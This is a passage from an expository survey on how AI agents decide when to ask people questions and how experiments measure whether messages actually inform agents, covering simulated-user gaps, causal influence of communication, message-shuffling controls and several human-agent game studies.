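Both methods were tested with simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked theirs by asking nine people to read finished conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers it rejected. In another test, the simulated user gave replies such as "just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time. REVOIR still did well, but this user was careless about answering questions rather than about noticing wrong answers.

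Other studies find larger gaps between real and simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, and when the agent made an error they tended to change course without objecting. GPT-4o-mini, which played the user in REVOIR's question-answering test, scored 72.1 out of 100 for its resemblance to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

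*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found the opposite error in a simulated user based on GPT-6 Luna. Huang took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with something the user said, and had a language model judge whether the assistant was right.

| The assistant's mistake | Real users who objected | Simulated users who objected |
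|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong claim | 12% | 58% |
| Disagreed without good reason | 24% | 49% |

The percentages, which cover only users who replied, are far below the 86 percent that would make acting first the better policy in the parcel example. The comparison isn't exact, because when the assistant supports a user's wrong claim, the user usually believes it too, whereas the human with the parcel knows it is fragile. Even so, an agent that expects a correction every time it is wrong will act too soon, and tests with an unusually argumentative simulated user won't reveal this.

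### When the agent misjudges the stakes

The calculation also depends on how bad the agent thinks a mistake would be. Suppose the agent thinks that breaking a fragile parcel has a payoff of −5, when it is really −60. It expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 from fast delivery and 8.4 from asking, so it delivers quickly without asking. Its true average payoff is 3. The error leads the agent both to skip a valuable question and to take the riskier action.

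Dong and colleagues supplied the payoffs of 1 and 10 themselves, so their tests don't show whether a model can judge the stakes. The models estimated the probabilities, less accurately for diseases than for animals. Dong and colleagues reply that the method still worked well and should improve as models estimate probabilities better. In REVOIR, the model has to estimate payoffs as well as probabilities. In question answering, it scores its own draft without a reference answer, so it can check whether the draft addresses a guess but not whether the facts are right.

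### What a question costs the user

Someone also has to decide how heavily to penalize questions. Dong and colleagues penalize every question equally and describe this as a first approximation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set the word budgets and tested many of them. REVOIR beat the alternatives at nearly every relative weighting of clarifications and correct answers, with the best budget chosen for each weighting.

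Word count may be a poor measure of how much an agent's questions burden the user. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and judged which was more tiring for the user. They chose the conversation with wordier questions in only 57 percent of clear judgments, close to chance. A score for how unnecessary the questions were matched their choice 74 percent of the time. People seem to mind a question more when they have already answered it or when the agent could have looked up the answer.

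A designer can also limit the number of questions instead of penalizing each one. Across eight models and four kinds of customer service task, limits of one to three questions kept 86 to 94 percent of the total reward, but only 49 to 80 percent of the gain from asking. Each question takes one to three units of the user's attention, and questions beyond the third earned about 2 points out of 100 per unit. Users who value a unit of their attention at more than about 2 points are better off with the limit.

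Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule adapted from Dong and colleagues' method. With the same limit on questions and the same burden on the user, an agent using this rule earned 4.6 points less than one that chose its own questions. The adapted rule scored each question by how much it would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, not by how much it would raise the reward. The result is therefore further evidence against choosing questions only to reduce uncertainty, but Zhang and colleagues say it is not evidence against the original method.

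### Looking further ahead

REVOIR and Dong and colleagues' method both evaluate one question at a time, as if the agent would act right after the answer. This can miss questions that are useful only together, as in the door game if the agent knew neither where the parcel was going nor which door led there. Either answer alone would still leave the agent guessing, so neither question seems worth asking. If a correct choice is worth 1 and each question subtracts 0.1, asking both earns 0.8, while guessing earns 0.5 on average. The agent could avoid this problem by asking "Which door?" if the model proposed that question, so the harm depends on which questions the model proposes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limitation and leave longer planning to future work.

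*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that plans over many steps. When the agent lacks a fact, it can search old records for it, ask the human, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The model assigns separate penalties to notifying the human, the human's answering, and waiting. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. For example, if there is an even chance that the fact is in the records, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search succeeds with probability 0.25. The second succeeds with probability 0.17 if the first fails, and the third with probability 0.10 if both fail.

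An agent that has other work to do may have reason to ask sooner, because it can keep working while the human answers. It can also keep searching for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

When several agents share one human, which question the human should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. Suppose the human can answer one question per hour. An urgent agent has two hours of other work left, and each hour of delay to its task loses 3 points. Another agent has nothing else to do, and each hour it waits loses 1 point. The human should answer the idle agent first, because the urgent agent can use its answer just as well an hour later. If a second urgent agent is in the same position, the human should answer both urgent agents first. Answering the idle agent first would save 2 points by sparing it two hours of waiting, but lose 3 points by delaying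 one of the urgent agents by an hour. No priority score that each agent calculates only from its own situation can give the right order in both cases.

Wang and colleagues estimate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible cost on average, and reduced costs by 18 to 31 percent compared with three common rules for when to ask. Their model assumes that the human's answers are always correct and that the agents know how likely each search is to succeed.

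## Measuring informativeness in experiments

An agent that receives an answer and then succeeds might have succeeded without it. In the parcel game, we can calculate what a message is worth because we know every probability and payoff. Experimenters watching a real exchange usually don't know these, so they must infer from behavior whether the messages inform the agent.

### Sending information and using it

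*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) distinguishes two conditions that communication must meet. Positive signaling means that the messages depend on what the sender has observed or is about to do. Positive listening means that the messages change what the receiver does. When a person instructs an agent, positive signaling is seldom in doubt, so experiments mostly have to establish positive listening.

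Suppose half of all parcels are fragile, and each fragile parcel has a label that both the human and the agent can see. The human truthfully calls out "fragile" or "sturdy", but the agent's microphone is broken. The agent delivers labeled parcels slowly and the rest quickly. The human's words have one bit of mutual information with the parcel's state and one bit with the agent's speed, but they don't affect the speed. The pair would still earn 7 per parcel on average if the human kept quiet.

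Correlations can also miss real listening. In the door game, when the agent hears "It's for the offices", it goes east on half of its trips and west on the other half, depending on which door leads to the offices. Over many deliveries, the words and the choice of door have a mutual information of 0, even though the agent would pick the wrong door half the time without the words. Lowe and colleagues use a similar example to criticize instantaneous coordination, which is the mutual information between one player's message and the other's action. A positive score isn't sufficient evidence of listening when both players can see the same cue, as the broken microphone example shows, although Lowe and colleagues list it as sufficient.

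They propose a measure called the causal influence of communication, or CIC. It involves changing the message and leaving everything else alone:

1. Pick a situation and hold fixed everything the agent can observe apart from the message.
2. Give the agent each possible message in turn, and record how likely it is to take each action.
3. Calculate the mutual information between message and action in that situation.
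4. Repeat for many situations and average the results.

In symbols,

CIC = average over situations of Σₘ Σₐ p(m) p(a | o, m) log₂ [p(a | o, m) / p(a | o)]

where o is everything else the agent observes, and p(a | o) is the probability of action a averaged over the messages. If all messages have equal weight p(m), the CIC is 0 bits for the agent with the broken microphone and 1 bit in the door game.

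The published method weights each message by how often the speaker would send it in that situation. A truthful human would send only one message in each situation, so the score would be 0 even for an agent that obeyed every message. Weighting all messages equally avoids this problem.

A high CIC means that the messages influence the agent, but the influence may be harmful. An agent that did the opposite of every instruction would score as highly as one that obeyed.

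### Agents that signaled without listening

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to play games in which each player had two, four or eight actions. Both players could see the payoffs, which changed every round, and each could send the other a symbol before acting. The players' interests only partly overlapped, so these were not common-payoff games.

The players seemed to learn to announce their moves. Lowe and colleagues measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between a player's message and its own next action. They then repeated the training but replaced every message with random symbols before the other player saw it, so the players could not communicate. The table gives speaker consistency in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

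| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbols replace every message | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training for the part that picks messages | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Replacing the messages made no clear difference to speaker consistency and hardly changed the rewards (1.42 instead of 1.43 in the smallest game). For every game size, the causal influence of communication (CIC) was within 2 percent of its minimum in at least 89 percent of test games.

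The correlation arose because each player's network used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. During training, these layers learned to sort situations by the best action, so even an untrained message output tended to produce different symbols for different actions. The correlation nearly disappeared when each player had a separate network for messages.

Lowe and colleagues trained a separate network to predict a player's action from the payoffs and that player's message. Leaving out the message barely reduced the network's accuracy because the payoffs already gave most of the same information, so the other player had little reason to listen.

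### Removing, replacing and shuffling messages

The most direct test is to remove the messages and see whether the payoff falls. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) removed communication, memory, or reasoning from teams of language models. Coordination fell most without communication. But a network trained with messages may fail without them simply because the input is unfamiliar. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training one agent with messages and another without them from the start. In experiments with people, separate groups with and without messages serve the same purpose.

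An experimenter can also keep the channel open and shuffle the messages, so that each one arrives with the wrong case. This can give a different answer. In the original parcel game, where 10 percent of parcels are fragile, an agent with truthful reports earns 9.4 on average, and one with no reports earns 4. If someone shuffles the reports and the agent still trusts them, it delivers 90 percent of parcels quickly, whether or not they are sturdy, and earns

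0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1

Shuffling the reports makes the agent earn 6.3 less, but the reports add only 5.4. The agent loses the other 0.9 by trusting irrelevant reports. If it had time to learn that the shuffled reports were useless, it would go back to delivering slowly and earn 4, and the two tests would agree.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, use this difference to split the effect of a message in two:

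current message − no message = (another case's message − no message) + (current message − another case's message)

The first part is the effect of receiving any message of that kind, and the second is the effect of its content. In the parcel game, these were −0.9 and 6.3, which add up to 5.4. Zhang and Emu applied the method to pairs of language models that passed on their internal states instead of text while solving mathematics problems. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

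| Model and problems | Total effect | Any message | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the content of the messages helped, but receiving a message at all hurt slightly more, so a test that simply removed the messages would suggest that they did almost nothing. In the last row, most of the gain remained when the message was about a different problem. Each test used only 40 to 100 problems, so some of these figures are uncertain, including the effect of content in the last row.

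The text of a message can also affect a model in ways unrelated to its meaning. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small language models that used software tools. When a tool call failed, the transcript recorded the call and an error message, which made every model more likely to write the same call again. The models repeated it exactly in 19 percent of cases, compared with 0 percent before the failure. Most of the effect remained when a neutral result replaced the error message, so it came mainly from having the failed call in the transcript. Some models could interpret the error message, but the tendency to copy was much stronger.

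These tests work only if the experimenter changes one thing at a time. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) reversed corrupted agents' moves both in the transcript that others read and in the game itself, so its results can't separate the harm of a false message from the harm of a bad move.

Random messages are another useful control. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) had agents based on four language models play four games with messages in ordinary language, numerical signals or random sequences. Structured messages changed the payoffs for most games and models, but in no predictable direction. The numbers the agents sent were not random and were mostly associated with the payoffs, but people found them hard to interpret.

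### Advice between players of video games

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ordinary written advice helps people and a computer model. The ten video games showed only colored squares, and players had to discover what each color did and how to win. The researchers assigned 120 people to three groups, which played with no advice, with advice from an earlier human player, or with advice written by the model.

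The model considers many possible sets of rules and updates its beliefs using both its own experience and the advice:

P(rules | experience, advice) ∝ P(experience | rules) × P(advice | rules) × P(rules)

A language model estimates the second factor, the probability that someone who believed a given set of rules would write the advice. For example, a warning to avoid yellow is more likely from someone who thinks yellow squares kill the player. The full model is therefore a pragmatic listener that also learns by playing.

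Human advice reduced the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25, and the model's from 2.5 to 1.25. Colas and colleagues also compared whole learning curves, using a score from 0 to 1 that rises when players complete more levels or complete them sooner. Advice raised this score by 0.12 for people and 0.04 for the model. The model may have had less room to improve because it already learned quickly. A version given the true rules solved most games in its first life.

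Eighty-eight percent of the messages described how the game worked, 74 percent explained how a player could lose, and 64 percent explained how to win. About 11 percent contained mistakes. Longer messages and those with detailed winning conditions helped most. In four games, players who had read a warning about a danger died 37 to 67 percent less often. In a game about combining objects, players who knew they could create tools found the essential combinations 43 to 83 percent faster.

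Advice helped least in games that depended on quick reactions, such as shooting at attackers. The model also gained little from human advice when people described complicated rules imprecisely or left out an important discovery. Wrong advice could stop players from exploring. One person and one run of the model received a false warning about green blocks and avoided them for the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average. Even correct advice could limit exploration. In a game with two good strategies, when each model player passed advice to the next, a message about one strategy could keep later players from trying the other.

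The comparison between groups is good evidence that receiving advice helped. The evidence about which messages helped is weaker because the writers chose what to include. Someone who explained the winning conditions may also have understood the game better or written more clearly.

### Choosing which trap to reveal

*A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* (2025) uses the same measure of relevance as Jiang's monster experiments. A player crosses a five-by-five map containing three monsters that only a helper can see. The player earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step and 100 for each monster in the way. The helper can point to just one monster before the player sets off.

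The relevance of pointing to a monster is

Relevance(u) = V(player's belief after u) − V(player's belief before u)

where V predicts what the player would do with that belief, then scores those moves using the helper's knowledge of the map. This is the value of a message as seen by someone who knows the true state. Suppose the player would choose at random between two equally short routes, one with a monster and one without. Pointing to the monster saves an average loss of 50, so its relevance is 50. Pointing to a monster that no short route passes has a relevance close to 0.

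These messages are equally informative when measured in bits. Monsters occupy 3 of the 23 squares other than the start and the goal, so learning that a particular square holds a monster changes a literal listener's belief by 2.9 bits, whichever monster it is.

In the first experiment, 20 students helped a computer-controlled player by pointing to monsters. They chose a monster that was on none of the shortest routes in only 4 percent of trials. On the seven maps where one monster was far more relevant than usual, they chose it 81 percent of the time. On some maps, every shortest route that passed through one monster also passed through a second. Pointing to the first still left the player likely to run into the second, while pointing to the second steered the player away from both. Students chose the more useful monster 80 percent of the time.

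The relevance model matched 58.2 percent of the students' choices, compared with 42.1 percent for GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and a third for picking at random. When one monster blocked the way to another, GPT-4 usually chose the less useful one, even though it described its strategy much as the students described theirs. This mismatch is a reason to measure what a system does with information instead of asking how it decides. The comparison is too old to be evidence about current models.

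In the second experiment, people played with hints from a computer, which pointed to either the most relevant monster or the one nearest the start. On the 18 maps where these were different monsters, players earned 59.1 with the relevant hint and 40.2 with the other. They also rated the relevant hints more helpful, at 5.7 out of 9 compared with 5.0. Each hint was a true statement about one square, so the difference in earnings came from which fact the computer chose. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 20 players, all students.

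### Gnomes at Night

In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024) tested the effect of removing communication in an experiment with 150 people. In the board game Gnomes at Night, two players take turns moving one piece through a maze toward a treasure. Each sees different walls, and only one can see the treasure. Participants played five rounds with another person, with an agent that could exchange messages, or with an agent that used the same planning method but couldn't communicate.

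The agent used GPT-3.5 to translate each human message into one of nine simple meanings, such as "left" or "reject". When the human rejected a move, the agent recorded a wall there and stopped including that move in its plans.

People reached the treasure in fewer turns with the communicating agent than with the mute one in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was statistically significant. The exception was the last round, where a long wall blocked the way and the players needed to plan many moves together. Messages about the next step were of little use there, and pairs of people did much better than people paired with either agent.

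The agent sent 17.6 messages per round, about twice as many as its human partner, and its messages were about twice as long. Two people playing together sent about 7.3 each. Because the agent was informing the human as well as learning from them, the experiment measures the value of the whole exchange and can't show how much of the gain came from the human's messages.

The choice of payoff also affected the comparison. People with the communicating agent finished faster than pairs of people in four rounds, but Chen and colleagues suggest that this may just reflect the time two people spend typing. In a separate test, the agent interpreted messages with only 74 percent accuracy, which is a limitation of an older model.

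### Other explanations for a better score

A longer message may help because it contains more useful facts, or because it gives the agent more text to work with. Colas and colleagues found that longer advice helped more, which fits either explanation. Longer messages aren't always better. In a game from *MASBench* (2026), language models scored best with a fixed protocol, which also made their messages much shorter. Zhang and Emu control for length by choosing replacement messages of about the same length as the originals.

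An agent that already knows a task has little to learn from any message about it. To check for this, Zhang and Emu had the receiver write a message to itself with the same amount of computation. On school mathematics, the smaller model did 5.17 points better with its partner's message about the right problem than with one about a different problem. But it did about 2 points worse with its partner's message than with its own, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The content helped, but there was no sign that the agent needed a partner to provide it. A designer who wants to measure what a human contributes should choose facts that the agent can't work out or remember from training. The hidden rules of the video games were meant to be facts of this kind.

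Experiments with simulated humans can overstate how useful real people's messages are. Colas and colleagues' model learned better from model-written advice than from human advice, even when the model wrote its advice after watching human players' games, so the cause was probably the style of the messages rather than better knowledge. People included analogies, feelings and general strategies that the model couldn't use. The users interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) mostly commented on particular outputs and seldom gave enough detail for an agent to act on.

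Text can also leave out part of what people communicate. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), experts could write to an agent, edit its files and change its plans. Agents that learned from all these actions gained 3.0 percent more in writing tasks and 7.6 percent more in data visualization than agents that learned only from the messages. A simulated user that only writes messages would not provide this extra information.

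Finally, the payoff can fail to show what an agent has learned. In the parcel game, "fragile" doesn't change the agent's speed, so a test that ends with the delivery would find no sign that the agent had listened. Asking the agent to stack the parcel afterward would show that it had understood. The mushroom experiment addressed this problem by scoring messages over later patches as well as the current one. Chen and colleagues could inspect their agent's record of walls directly. The record matched the general layout of the human's side of the maze but included some walls that didn't exist.

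A poor payoff doesn't show where communication failed. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) distinguish three possible causes: the format leaves out necessary information, the sender picks the wrong facts, or the receiver misuses what it gets. They tell these causes apart by checking which facts reached the receiver and comparing its answers with those of the same model given all the evidence.

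Experiments from November 2026 tested this with two tasks. In the first, two agents had to decide whether a product fitted an order. They gave 44 correct answers out of 60 when they exchanged their estimated probabilities, and 60 out of 60 when they passed on the specifications. In the second, one agent had an error code and the other had a table of what to do for each code. One model, Gemma, failed to send the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, so its partner couldn't identify the right entry.

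The agent holding a table of 1,024 entries could send the whole table in a compact code of at most 256 tokens. The receiver, Qwen3.5-27B, then had all the information it needed, but it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly when it could use up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly from the same messages.
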